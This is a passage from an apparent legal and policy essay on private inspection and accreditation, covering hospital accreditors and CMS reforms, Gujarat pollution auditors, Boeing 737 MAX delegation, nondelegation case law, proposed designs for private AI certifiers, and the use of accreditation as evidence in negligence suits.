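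Of the patients admitted during survey weeks, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 0.01 to 0.22), or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. The researchers also assigned random survey dates to the hospitals 1,000 times, and the real drop was larger than 99.5 percent of the resulting differences. The drop was largest in major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41 to 5.93 percent.

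Mortality went back up when the surveyors left. The researchers could not identify what the staff had done differently, since the number of admissions, the length of stay and their other measures hardly changed. They suspected that staff were paying more attention. If so, inspection can improve care, at least for a few days, but the surveyors were also grading better care than the hospitals usually provided.

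Advance warning makes this worse. CMS found that some accreditors had been giving facilities up to an hour's notice. Some facilities could guess the date because the accreditor came in the same week of every cycle or let them rule out inconvenient days. Hospitals defended giving notice by saying that impostors had posed as surveyors and that staff needed time to verify who was coming. CMS answered that staff could check credentials at the door. Its new rule forbids any notice, but it cannot stop people from being careful while surveyors are in the building. The hospitals in the mortality study had supposedly had no warning either.

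### Selling advice to the hospital you inspect

A hospital chooses and pays its accreditor, and CMS acknowledged that an accreditor's business model is "geared toward retention" of its clients. The agency was more concerned about accreditors' consulting businesses. Four of the nine accreditors offer paid consulting, and some advertise mock surveys that show a hospital what to expect from the real one.

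CMS described how an accreditor's consulting work could distort its surveys. The accreditor might overlook problems at a client hospital to show that its advice had worked, or exaggerate problems at other hospitals to persuade them to buy advice. CMS asked for comments in 2018 and received 128, which split about evenly over whether there was a conflict of interest. Accreditors and the facilities that used their consulting mostly thought there was not. They said that "firewalls" kept the consultants and surveyors apart, and one accreditor noted that GAO had reviewed its firewall and found no concerns.

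CMS replied that a firewall was not enough, because a conflict could affect the final accreditation decision even if the surveyors knew nothing about the consulting. This is plausible, but the agency argued mainly from incentives and individual incidents, and did not show that accreditors had been more lenient with their consulting clients. It also said it had seen no evidence that larger facilities using consultants consistently did better on surveys than smaller ones without them.

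Individual surveyors can have conflicts too. Many also work in hospitals, which is part of why they are useful. In one case an accreditor surveyed a rehabilitation facility where one of its surveyors had an administrative job, without telling CMS. Accreditors' board members often run hospitals that the accreditor inspects.

### What the June 2026 rule changed

CMS proposed its reforms in February 2024 and completed them more than two years later. They take effect on June 16, 2027. Several of the proposals were weaker by then:

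| Subject | Proposed in 2024 | Adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid consulting that the rule restricts | Any education for which the accreditor charges a fee | Simulated surveys with written findings and help in correcting problems |
| Accreditor's reports on its consulting clients | Twice a year | When CMS asks, and with each application for approval |
| Surveyors' declarations of interests | Every year | When CMS asks, and with each application for approval |
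| Check surveys | Repeat surveys by the state as well as joint surveys | Joint surveys only |
| Disparity rates | One for missed deficiencies and one for the survey process | Survey process only |
| Public correction plan | After a poor score on either rate | After a poor score on joint surveys |

An accreditor may not sell these consulting services to a facility before its first survey, in the 12 months before a later survey, or in response to a complaint it has received about the facility. In the usual three-year cycle, these restrictions still allow sales during the first two years. The facility can hire an independent consultant or another accreditor at any time. CMS also requires accreditors to use separate staff for consulting and forbids surveyors from marketing the services.

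The 12-month ban may be awkward to enforce. One commenter pointed out that the consultants would need the surveyors to tell them when each client's next survey was due, and CMS agreed. CMS requires accreditors to keep survey dates unpredictable and to keep their surveying and consulting divisions apart, yet it relies on the surveyors to give the consultants the approximate date.

CMS adopted some measures much as it had proposed them. An accreditor's surveyors, owners and other employees must stay out of the inspection of any facility in which they or close relatives have had an interest in the past two years, though the restriction does not name board members. Surveyors must take the same online training as state inspectors. An accreditor's standards must include the wording of Medicare's conditions. Between 2017 and September 2021, CMS received 22 applications from accreditors and sent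 them all back because the standards were not comparable to Medicare's. Until now, a facility could keep its accreditation after losing its Medicare agreement over safety. Under the new rule, when CMS ends a facility's agreement, the accreditor must withdraw its accreditation within five business days of being told.

The most important change is the end of the repeat surveys. In 2024 CMS proposed keeping them alongside the joint surveys. Most commenters wanted them gone, saying they burdened hospitals with two full inspections in 60 days and measured accreditors unfairly. CMS accepted this, removed the "rate of disparity" from its regulations and dropped the measure that would have replaced it. In a fact sheet, CMS (2026) presents the joint surveys as a new way to monitor accreditors but does not mention that they replace the old one.

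Ending the repeat surveys seems a mistake. In the same rule, CMS relied on them to argue that accreditors needed stricter oversight, saying that the missed deficiencies had "amplified" its concerns. CMS will now have no routine estimate of how often accreditors miss serious problems. State inspectors will still find some of these problems when they investigate complaints, but complaints do not come from a representative sample of hospitals. CMS could have kept a small number of repeat surveys to test whether good scores on the joint surveys mean that accreditors are finding more of these problems.

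The joint surveys may not surprise accreditors either, although the rule says accreditors must not know about them beforehand. During the pilot, accreditors often changed their survey dates at the last minute, and CMS had to rearrange its observers' travel. The agency said it might therefore have to use "a degree of discretion" in enforcing the requirement.

At least one accreditor, ACHC, was not greatly troubled by the reforms. In *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026), it told clients that CMS had already communicated almost everything in the rule to accreditors.

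### When the auditor no longer depends on the client

Under the new rule, the hospital still chooses and pays its inspector. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when that arrangement changes.

Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid their auditors. Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under a different system for two years. They made several changes at once:

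- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to pay for a proper audit.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of the factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

The engineers also took measurements at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions. The auditors at these factories reported that 7 percent of boiler chimneys exceeded the limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59 percent. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

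Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly under the new one, so it is unlikely that the experiment had merely attracted better auditors. Factories responded by cutting their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate readings. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors as policy.

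This is the strongest evidence available that the way auditors get their work and their money affects what they report, because it comes from a randomized experiment in a working regulatory system. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they could not say how much each contributed. Random assignment might achieve little without the repeat measurements. (CMS has just given up its own version of those.)

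The result may also not fully apply to hospitals. An engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions and compare the reading with the auditor's, but two honest surveyors can disagree about whether a hospital supervises its nurses adequately. And the Gujarat auditors often made up their readings, whereas the American check surveys show only that accreditors miss things, which could result from haste or poor methods as easily as from a wish to please the client.

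### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The auditors in Gujarat worked for separate firms, but in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's own employees act on the agency's behalf. Boeing selects and pays these employees, who check whether parts of a new design meet federal safety rules. The FAA decides which parts of the work to delegate.

The FAA has practical reasons for relying on manufacturers for certification work. Aircraft are highly complex, manufacturers employ most of the experts, and aviation has had a very good safety record under this system. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

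Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down automatically if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and it relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA had delegated more of the work as the project went on, from about a third of Boeing's certification plans early on to 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing also made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not realize this. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that information about the software had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with each other, so it was hard for anyone to see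 how it fitted together.

A House committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about problems and did not pass them on. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly. Boeing considered that such a delay could be catastrophic, but nobody told the FAA. The committee also obtained a 2016 internal survey in which 39 percent of the Boeing employees with delegated authority who responded said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and about 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

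The crashes had causes other than delegation. Boeing misjudged how quickly pilots would react, and in 2021 it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Those two were not meant to be independent inspectors, and they could also have misled a regulator that did all its own inspections. But by delegating, the FAA had made itself more dependent on what Boeing chose to tell it. Something similar could happen with any inspector, private or public, who knows much less about the product than its maker does.

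In December 2020 Congress kept the delegation system but tightened it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees a manufacturer selects, and managers who interfere with them can face penalties. Before delegating work on a critical design feature, the agency must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production defects. In September 2025 it gave some of that authority back, and Boeing and FAA inspectors began issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

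## May a government hand inspection to a private body?

Boeing may issue safety certificates only because the FAA lets it, and the agency has shown that it can withdraw that permission. This control also matters in constitutional law. The US Constitution gives legislative, executive and judicial power to Congress, the president and the federal courts. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, they may not pass that power on to a private organization, though they may get advice and help from one. Most disputes about the doctrine concern whether a private organization is only helping or is exercising government power.

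### Two coal laws

The leading case against giving government power to private parties is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let a majority of coal producers and miners set working hours for the entire industry and minimum wages in each district. A mine owner could refuse to take part, but would then pay a prohibitive tax and lose the right to sell coal to the government or its contractors. The Supreme Court considered participation compulsory. It called the arrangement "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" and struck it down under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from losing liberty or property without due process of law.

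In the key passage, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the Court contrasted officials, who are "presumptively disinterested", with "private persons whose interests may be and often are adverse" to those of others in the same business. The law let coal companies that wanted the rules impose them on companies that did not.

Four years later the Court upheld a different coal law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*. Boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, but a government commission could approve, reject or change them. In *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, a Justice Department filing in a current case, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) stress that the boards "function[ed] subordinately" to the commission and that the commission determined the prices. The producers on those boards presumably cared about their rivals' prices as much as the producers of 1936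 had cared about their rivals' wages, but the important difference was that a public body now made the final decision.

### The patients at Trenton

In *Cospito v. Heckler* (Garth, 1984), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, applied this rule to the Joint Commission. In 1973 the Joint Commission found major deficiencies in treatment, staffing and fire safety at Trenton Psychiatric Hospital, a state institution. It gave the hospital one year's accreditation, found many of the same problems in 1974, and refused to renew after another survey in 1975.

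The federal government then stopped the patients' Medicare and Medicaid benefits. Some also lost a Social Security allowance for small comforts, up to $25 a month, which a few had been saving for visits home. The children's unit later regained its accreditation retroactively, and the government repaid those patients. The adult unit did not regain its accreditation until 1981, and its patients got nothing for the years in between. They sued, arguing among other things that Congress had unconstitutionally let a private body decide whether they received public benefits.

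Their argument was stronger than it would have been for a general hospital, which could have asked for a state inspection instead. The Medicare statute made Joint Commission accreditation part of the definition of a "psychiatric hospital". The one exception was for a "distinct part" of an institution, which could qualify if it met requirements "equivalent" to the Joint Commission's, "as determined by the Secretary" of the responsible department.

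The majority relied on this exception. The Secretary could survey one part of a hospital after another until the whole institution qualified. He also decided what was "equivalent", so he did not have to copy the Joint Commission's standards, and he had treated his own 32 pages of rules for general hospitals as equivalent. The majority found "no real delegation of authority" to the Joint Commission, so it did not decide whether such a delegation would have been constitutional.

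Judge Becker dissented. He read "equivalent" literally. On his reading, the Secretary could correct the Joint Commission if it misapplied its own standards to a hospital, but could do nothing if the standards themselves were bad. The Joint Commission did not have to listen to patients when it wrote those standards, and no court or agency could review them. He added in a footnote that nobody seemed ever to have used the exception for an entire institution, and called it "more theoretical than real".

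Becker had the better reading of the statute. The majority seems to have stretched "equivalent" to save the law, though there was little need to, since Congress had removed the accreditation requirement three weeks before the decision. Becker suspected that constitutional worries were the reason. But the majority opinion is the precedent, and it credited the government with a power it had apparently never used.

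The patients also lost their claim to a hearing. Many of them had been committed involuntarily and could not simply move to an accredited hospital. Garth nevertheless followed a 1980 decision about nursing homes, in which the Supreme Court treated the residents' losses as an indirect effect of enforcing standards against the facility. People who depend on a certified institution may therefore have no constitutional right to be heard when it loses its certificate.

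The original Medicare law of 1965, with its conclusive presumption, would have been harder to defend than the law in *Cospito*, although it did not force any hospital to seek accreditation. A similar challenge would probably fail today because CMS can now overrule the accreditors.

### A private company that did the arithmetic

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* on June 27, 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet services with compulsory contributions from telecommunications companies. A private non-profit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, prepares the financial estimates that the FCC uses to set the contribution rate each quarter.

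Notice & Comment's *What FCC v. Consumers’ Research Means for the Future of the Nondelegation* (2025) quotes Justice Kagan's description of two possible problems: Congress might have given its power to the FCC, or the FCC might have given its power to a private company. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had not decided that either step was unlawful by itself. According to Weil's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge* (2025), it held that the combination made the scheme unconstitutional.

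The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. It described the company as "broadly subordinate" to the FCC because it had to follow the FCC's rules and anyone who objected to its decisions could ask the FCC for a fresh review. Inside Global Tech's *Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of the Universal Service Fund* (2025) also quotes the Court's description of the company as "just doing arithmetic". The Court rejected the combination theory because combining two arguments that each failed did not produce a valid one.

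This helps anyone designing a certification scheme, but perhaps less than the result suggests. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* summarizes the company's role as giving "non-binding advice". A certifier that decides whether a hospital supervises its nurses properly, or whether an AI model's safeguards are good enough, exercises much more judgement than that.

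### Horses and stockbrokers

The hardest current cases concern a private body that both writes rules and punishes people for breaking them. In 2020 Congress put the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a non-profit corporation, in charge of anti-doping and track safety. Owners, trainers and jockeys must register with it and obey its rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises the Authority.

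Under the original law, the Authority proposed rules and the FTC had to approve any that were consistent with the statute and the FTC's own regulations. The FTC could not rewrite them. The Fifth Circuit held in November 2022 that this gave the Authority too much power. Congress quickly amended the law so that the FTC could "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended law accept this change.

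Courts disagree about whether the Authority's enforcement powers are constitutional. The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches and impose fines or suspensions. Anyone it punishes can have an FTC judge reconsider the case from the beginning, and the FTC itself can then do the same. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, upheld this arrangement in December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC could control the Authority's enforcement in advance by changing the rules and could correct individual decisions afterwards. Chief Judge Sutton wrote that the Authority "lacks the final say" (Bloomberg Law, *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional*, 2025).

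The Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement provisions on June 11, 2026. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) explains that the judges did not regard later review of a penalty as control over the searches and subpoenas that came before it. This objection is serious because the FTC cannot undo a search by canceling the fine that followed. A suspension may also remain in force during an appeal unless the FTC or its judge puts it on hold, so a trainer who eventually wins may have lost months of work.

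The government's reply is partly procedural. The challengers attacked the law as a whole, so they had to show that it could never operate constitutionally. As a counterexample, Sauer and colleagues give the rule on how often a jockey may strike a horse. If the Authority watches a video of the race and decides that the jockey broke the rule, the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself, so the Authority has in effect only made a recommendation. The example is convincing for this rule, but a surprise search of a stable is a much harder case.

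Congress modelled the horseracing law on the regulation of stockbrokers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), also a private body, writes rules for brokers and disciplines them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Fifth Circuit thought FINRA was different because the SEC can enforce the rules itself, remove FINRA's directors and cancel its registration, while the FTC has none of these powers over the horseracing body.

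In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), however, the federal appeals court in Washington held at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion can close a brokerage immediately, so a successful appeal might come too late to save it. The court otherwise let FINRA's disciplinary case continue. In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

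The Supreme Court has already sent the horseracing cases back to the lower courts, after *Consumers' Research*. The Authority (HISA 2025) welcomed those orders because they left the law in force. Oklahoma and its allies asked the Court in May 2026 to review their defeat in the Sixth Circuit, and in August the government and the Authority each asked it to review their defeat in the Fifth. On August 28, with all three petitions pending, the Justice Department urged the justices to take the Fifth Circuit case and hold Oklahoma's petition. The Fifth Circuit had suspended its ruling by then. The Eighth Circuit, which upheld the law in 2024, had not issued a new decision by July.

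### What has decided the cases

Courts have usually cared less about who drafts a standard than about whether an agency can reject or change it. Coal producers proposed prices in *Sunshine*, and the horseracing body still proposes its own rules. The Fifth Circuit required that the agency be able to change the rules as well as reject them, although a district court in Kentucky had upheld the original horseracing law without that power.

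Courts have also upheld several schemes, including the one in *Consumers' Research*, partly because the agency could reverse the private body's individual decisions. They have not settled how soon the agency must be able to step in. *Alpine* and the Fifth Circuit's latest decision suggest that review may have to come earlier when a private body can do damage that is hard to repair.

Competition between the private body and the people it judges was central to *Carter Coal*, but *Sunshine* shows that strong public control can make up for it. The Joint Commission's member organizations included the American Hospital Association, but the majority in *Cospito* did not object to this once it had decided that the Secretary was in charge. Congress was more careful with horseracing and gave five of the nine seats on the Authority's board to people from outside the industry.

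### State constitutions

A state that relies on private AI certifiers faces partly different rules from the federal government. The US Constitution's division of power between Congress, the president and the courts does not bind state legislatures, but its guarantee of due process does. In 1928 the Supreme Court used that guarantee to strike down a Seattle ordinance that let neighbours block a home for poor elderly people.

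A scheme that passes the federal test could still fail under a state constitution, because some state courts are stricter than the federal ones. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that let a foundation run by cotton growers charge other growers for a pest-control programme. The court listed eight considerations for such cases, including whether a state agency meaningfully reviews the private body's actions, whether the body has a financial interest that conflicts with its public job, and whether it applies its rules to individuals as well as writing them.

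Many state courts also let a legislature adopt an existing private code but not later changes to it. This could be awkward for AI, where testing standards may need frequent revision. A state can reduce the legal risk by having an agency approve each new version.

### Two designs for AI certification

A legislature that wants private bodies to certify AI systems could let each certifier write a plan covering its tests, pass marks and follow-up checks. An agency would then have to accept or reject the plan without changing it. Alternatively, the agency could set the criteria, designate certifiers that meet them, and withdraw the designation from any that do poor work. Both designs are simpler than the successive versions of California's SB 813.

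The fixed plan resembles the original horseracing law and has the same weakness. If the agency must accept every plan that meets a few general requirements in the statute, the certifier makes most of the policy. An agency that could refuse any plan it thought too weak would be in a stronger position, at least at the start. But researchers might discover a new way to bypass models' safeguards six months later. If the agency cannot order the certifier to test for it, a private body controls the standard until the plan expires. The legislature could fix this with one sentence, much as Congress did for the FTC.

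The design with public criteria is much safer. It is close to Medicare's current arrangement, and the power to withdraw designation resembles the SEC's power to cancel FINRA's registration. It still leaves a gap if the agency can dismiss a certifier but cannot overturn a particular certificate. If the certifier had mistakenly passed the prescription checker that injured Ms Ruiz, and the certificate gave the developer a complete defence, she could lose her case even after the agency had dismissed the certifier. A developer wrongly refused a certificate would have the opposite complaint. The agency should therefore be able to review individual certificates, and it would help if developers could apply to the agency directly, as a hospital can choose a state survey.

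The certificate's legal effect probably matters too, though none of these cases involved a private certificate that blocked an injury suit. A certifier has little public power if its certificate is only evidence in court, but judges would have more reason to insist on real public control if the certificate conferred immunity from suit.

A certifier that is independent of AI developers does not compete with the firms it judges, even if they pay it. A body run by the largest developers would be more like the producers in *Carter Coal*, especially if a small rival needed its approval to sell a product. The agency's power to overrule that body would then be crucial. *Cospito* suggests that a court might find the formal power sufficient, but the small rival would still be subject to its competitors' judgment unless the agency had staff who could test a frontier model themselves.

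## Does accreditation prove reasonable care in court?

Unless a statute provides otherwise, a certificate in an injury suit is at most one piece of evidence of how carefully its holder behaved. Courts worked out how to treat such evidence largely by answering the older question of whether a firm can defend itself by showing that it followed common practice in its trade.

### Two tugs without working radios

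In March 1928 the tugs Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, around midnight in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and one barge from each tow sank off New Jersey. The evening radio forecast had predicted strengthening winds, but neither tug received it because the owner had not supplied radios and the crews' own sets were out of order.

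The trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they lacked radios, and the owner appealed. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit held the tugs liable, even though the owner had a respectable argument from custom, since only one coastal line equipped its tugs with radios. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, an abridged version of the opinion for economics students, includes the famous passage in which Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. He added that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

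Hand did not strictly need to go that far, because he found that tug owners had no settled custom about radios. Where some had thought a device necessary, he wrote, a court could at least say that they were right "and the others too slack". A good radio was also cheap, and it would have brought the forecast to the tugs in time.

Later courts adopted the broader rule anyway. So did the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose Restatements summarize the common law and often guide courts but don't bind them. Under section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, complying with custom is evidence that the defendant was not negligent, and departing from custom in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive.

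### The football player's leg

The leading case on accreditation is the Illinois Supreme Court's *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). Dorrence Darling, 18, broke his right leg playing college football on November 5, 1960. John Alexander, the doctor on emergency call at the hospital in Charleston, Illinois, set the leg and put it in a plaster cast.

Darling was soon in great pain. The Illinois Appellate Court later set out the nurses' notes at length. His toes were swollen on the first evening, and by the third day they were cold and he could not feel anyone touching them. Alexander cut a notch in the cast on the second day and cut about three inches further on the third. On the fourth he split the cast, and his saw cut the leg on both sides. One witness said the stench in the room was the worst he had smelled since World War II. The next day, the nurses recorded that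 Darling was crying and "begging for mother".

The hospital had two orthopaedic surgeons on its consulting staff, but Alexander called neither because, he testified, he thought everything was all right. After two weeks Darling moved to a hospital in St. Louis, where a surgeon found a great deal of dead tissue and concluded that swelling or bleeding inside the cast had interfered with the circulation. Several operations failed to save the leg, and in January the surgeons amputated it eight inches below the knee.

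Alexander settled for $40,000. The jury awarded $150,000 against the hospital, which the trial court reduced by the amount of the settlement.

The hospital had 46 beds, a state licence and accreditation from the Joint Commission. Darling's lawyers used the accreditation against it, arguing that the state's licensing regulations, the accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws together defined its duty, so that any breach made it liable for the resulting injury. Their complaint listed eight ways the hospital had fallen short of the standards of accredited hospitals, from too few trained nurses to an inadequate medical library.

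*Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital and Its Legacy* (Wiet, 2005) lists the accreditation standards that the appellate court considered relevant. One required "an adequate number of professional nurses" at the bedside. Another required the medical staff to carry out "constant analysis and review of the clinical work done in the hospital" and to have clear criteria for consulting other doctors.

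The hospital answered that it owed only the care that hospitals in its community customarily gave. It also argued that a corporation cannot practise medicine, so it had no power to tell a doctor what to do. Its only duty regarding its doctors, it said, was to choose them carefully.

The Illinois Supreme Court accepted neither side's account of the standard of care. It quoted Hand and held that custom should never be conclusive. Evidence of custom is admissible, the court explained, because it can indicate what is feasible, what the defendant should have known, and how far-reaching the consequences of a stricter standard might be. The court held that the regulations, standards and bylaws "performed much the same function". They helped the jury decide what was feasible and what the hospital knew or should have known, but did not conclusively determine the standard of care.

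The court then used the same documents to answer the hospital's claim that it had no power over its doctors. The court reasoned that because accreditors, state regulators and the hospital's own bylaws all assigned hospitals some responsibility for patients' care, the medical profession evidently thought it desirable and feasible for hospitals to take it. The hospital therefore owed Darling duties separate from Alexander's.

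The jury could find from the evidence that the hospital had breached those duties in two ways. Its nurses had not tested the circulation often enough, and skilled nurses would have recognized the danger, told the doctor and gone over his head if he did nothing. The hospital had also failed to review Alexander's work or require a consultation.

Wiet calls the decision the "Big Bang" of hospital liability and counts more than 340 cases that had cited it by 2005. He thinks the ruling on evidence was even more radical than the hospital's new duty, because it let claimants use almost any accreditation standard, licensing rule or bylaw. He also credits it with giving the Joint Commission's standards "teeth", since a hospital that ignored them now risked large damages as well as losing its accreditation.

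### How later courts have used written standards

Since *Darling*, lawyers have tried to use three kinds of accreditation evidence: the accreditor's written standards, the hospital's accredited status and the surveyors' findings. Courts have been most receptive to the written standards. In *Jones v. Chicago HMO*, Illinois extended *Darling* to health maintenance organizations, which combine insurance with medical care. The dispute was over how many patients one doctor could reasonably take on, and Wiet notes that the evidence included accreditation standards for these organizations.

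Relias Media's *Joint Commission standards cited by lawyer?* (2013) reports several other cases described by Victoria Vance, a lawyer who advises colleagues on defending hospitals. In *Wierzbicki v. United States* (2013), an elderly patient fell while nobody was watching her, injured her head and later died. The claimant's nursing expert cited the Joint Commission's patient safety goals to support her opinion that the hospital should have used a monitoring device such as a bed alarm. The federal court in South Dakota refused to dismiss the claim before trial because the expert had raised a genuine question about what the standard of care required.

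A Texas trial court also let a claim proceed in *Renaissance Healthcare Systems v. Swan* (2011). A surgeon had cut a patient's artery during a back operation and closed the wound without noticing. The patient's mother alleged that the hospital had a duty to follow the Joint Commission's standards on credentialing, the process of deciding which doctors may practise in a hospital. Her expert said that if the hospital had followed those standards, a more competent surgeon would have done the operation.

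These rulings let the claims go forward but did not find the hospitals negligent. A Washington appeals court went further in *Ripley v. Lanzer* (2009), describing a health facility's standard of care as "generally defined by" the Joint Commission's standards and the hospital's bylaws. According to Vance, the standards alone are still not indisputable evidence.

Breach of a standard also proves less when the claimant must show more than carelessness. In *Davenport v. Connecticut* (2012), a patient hanged himself from a plastic pipe that served as a shower rod in his hospital room. The claimants said the pipe violated Joint Commission standards, but because they were suing the state, they had to show recklessness to overcome its immunity. The court held that the alleged violation was not enough.

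Defendants can object that a written standard is hearsay, because it is a private organization's out-of-court statement, or that it is too general to apply without explanation. For example, a jury cannot tell from a requirement for "adequate" staffing how many nurses a particular ward needed on a particular night. The claimant normally needs an expert to connect the standard to the facts, and the defence can then test how well that expert knows the Joint Commission's work. Some courts have excluded the standards when the claimant could not make the connection.

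### What a hospital gains from its accredited status

Accreditation is much easier to prove than compliance with a particular standard, but it is less informative. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that 99 percent of the hospitals the Joint Commission surveyed between May 1995 and June 1998 fell into just two of its five accreditation levels. A jury that learns a hospital is accredited therefore learns very little about how it differs from other hospitals, and almost nothing about how its staff treated a particular patient.

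An Ohio statute gives accreditation more weight when a hospital is accused of negligently credentialing a doctor. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Peer review committee immunity*, a court presumes that the hospital was not negligent if it proves that the Joint Commission or one of three other named bodies had accredited it at the time. The claimant can rebut the presumption in only four ways. Two of these are to show that the hospital did not comply with all the accreditor's material credentialing requirements that applied to the doctor, or that it knew in time to act that a previously competent doctor had developed a pattern of incompetence.

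Mercy Medical Center relied on this presumption in *Filipovic v. Dash* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2006). Dragan Filipovic and his family alleged that the hospital had been careless in letting Dr. Surendra Dash practise there. The hospital asked for judgment on that claim without a trial and offered an affidavit from a member of its credentialing committee, who said that Dash had shown no pattern of incompetence.

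The trial judge refused and held the law unconstitutional, because he thought it abolished a claim that Ohio's highest court had recognized in 1990. The appeals court upheld the law but still did not grant the hospital judgment. A related section of the Ohio Revised Code, *Confidentiality of proceedings and records within scope of peer review committee* (2014), keeps the committee's records out of both pretrial disclosure and the trial, so the family could not get them. But they might get the same facts from the original sources and rebut the presumption that way. The court also thought the affidavit was partly opinion and gave little basis for a conclusion. It sent the case back to the trial court, which might have to consider again whether the family had rebutted the presumption.

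So even with a statute in its favor, the hospital could not end the case just by proving it was accredited. The Ohio law also makes the written standards more important, because a claimant who proves a material breach of the credentialing standards defeats the presumption that accreditation creates.

### Why juries rarely see the survey

The survey itself could be the most useful evidence of the three, but it is also the hardest to obtain. It might show that inspectors had warned the hospital about the problem that injured the claimant, or that they had examined the ward and found nothing wrong.

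In *Niven v. Siqueira* (Illinois Supreme Court, 1985), the claimants sued over several brain operations performed on Todd Niven between 1975 and 1977. They alleged that Northwestern Memorial Hospital had not properly reviewed the surgeon's right to perform the operations, and they offered the Joint Commission's standards as the standard of care. They then subpoenaed the Joint Commission's records on the hospital for 1972 to 1982, including survey reports and the hospital's own reports between surveys. The Joint Commission's president refused to hand over the records, so the trial court held him in contempt and fined him $10.

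He won on appeal. The Supreme Court held that accreditation documents in the Joint Commission's possession were privileged under a state law on medical studies, as the Illinois Appellate Court later explained in *Doe v. Illinois Masonic Medical Center*. The law was meant to encourage "candid and voluntary" efforts to improve hospitals. The claimants could still plead the published standards but could not find out from the Joint Commission whether its surveyors thought the hospital had met them.

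Supporters of this privilege argue that hospitals will hide their problems from surveyors if an injured patient's lawyer can read the report. That danger is real, but the privilege can deprive claimants of valuable evidence. In 2018 another Illinois appeals court held that a claimant's concern about losing valuable information did not justify disclosure of a hospital's internal quality reviews and its reports to outside commissions, according to the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2018). An opinion published by the Illinois Courts the same year describes a hospital that withheld several papers, including a report it had made about itself to the Joint Commission. When the trial judge asked the hospital to black out the parts it considered privileged, it blacked out everything except the printed headings.

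Texas has followed a similar rule. In *Humana Hospital Corp. v. Spears-Petersen* (1993), the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas held that the Joint Commission's reports on a San Antonio hospital were privileged in a malpractice suit. But in *Mallik v. Brink*, a court applying Pennsylvania statutes held that a hospital's voluntary report to a private organization was not peer review, and so was not protected. Such reports have since gained protection in Pennsylvania, according to *Sentinel event report to The Joint Commission now privileged in Pennsylvania*.

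The privilege does not always cover what a hospital does in response to a review. In *Richter v. Diamond*, which concerned the surgeon from the Niven case, the Illinois Supreme Court held that restrictions on his right to practise at a hospital were not confidential, even if they had resulted from a confidential review. A claimant could therefore learn that the hospital had restricted a surgeon, but not what his colleagues had said about him.

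Criminal investigators may also be able to obtain accreditation surveys that patients cannot. AORN's *How Confidential Is Your Accreditation Survey?* describes how a federal prosecutor obtained the Joint Commission's inspection records for a Kansas pain clinic, covering 2006 to August 2009. McGeary found in 1990 that some states treated the surveys as public documents, so a family's access to a survey can depend on the state.

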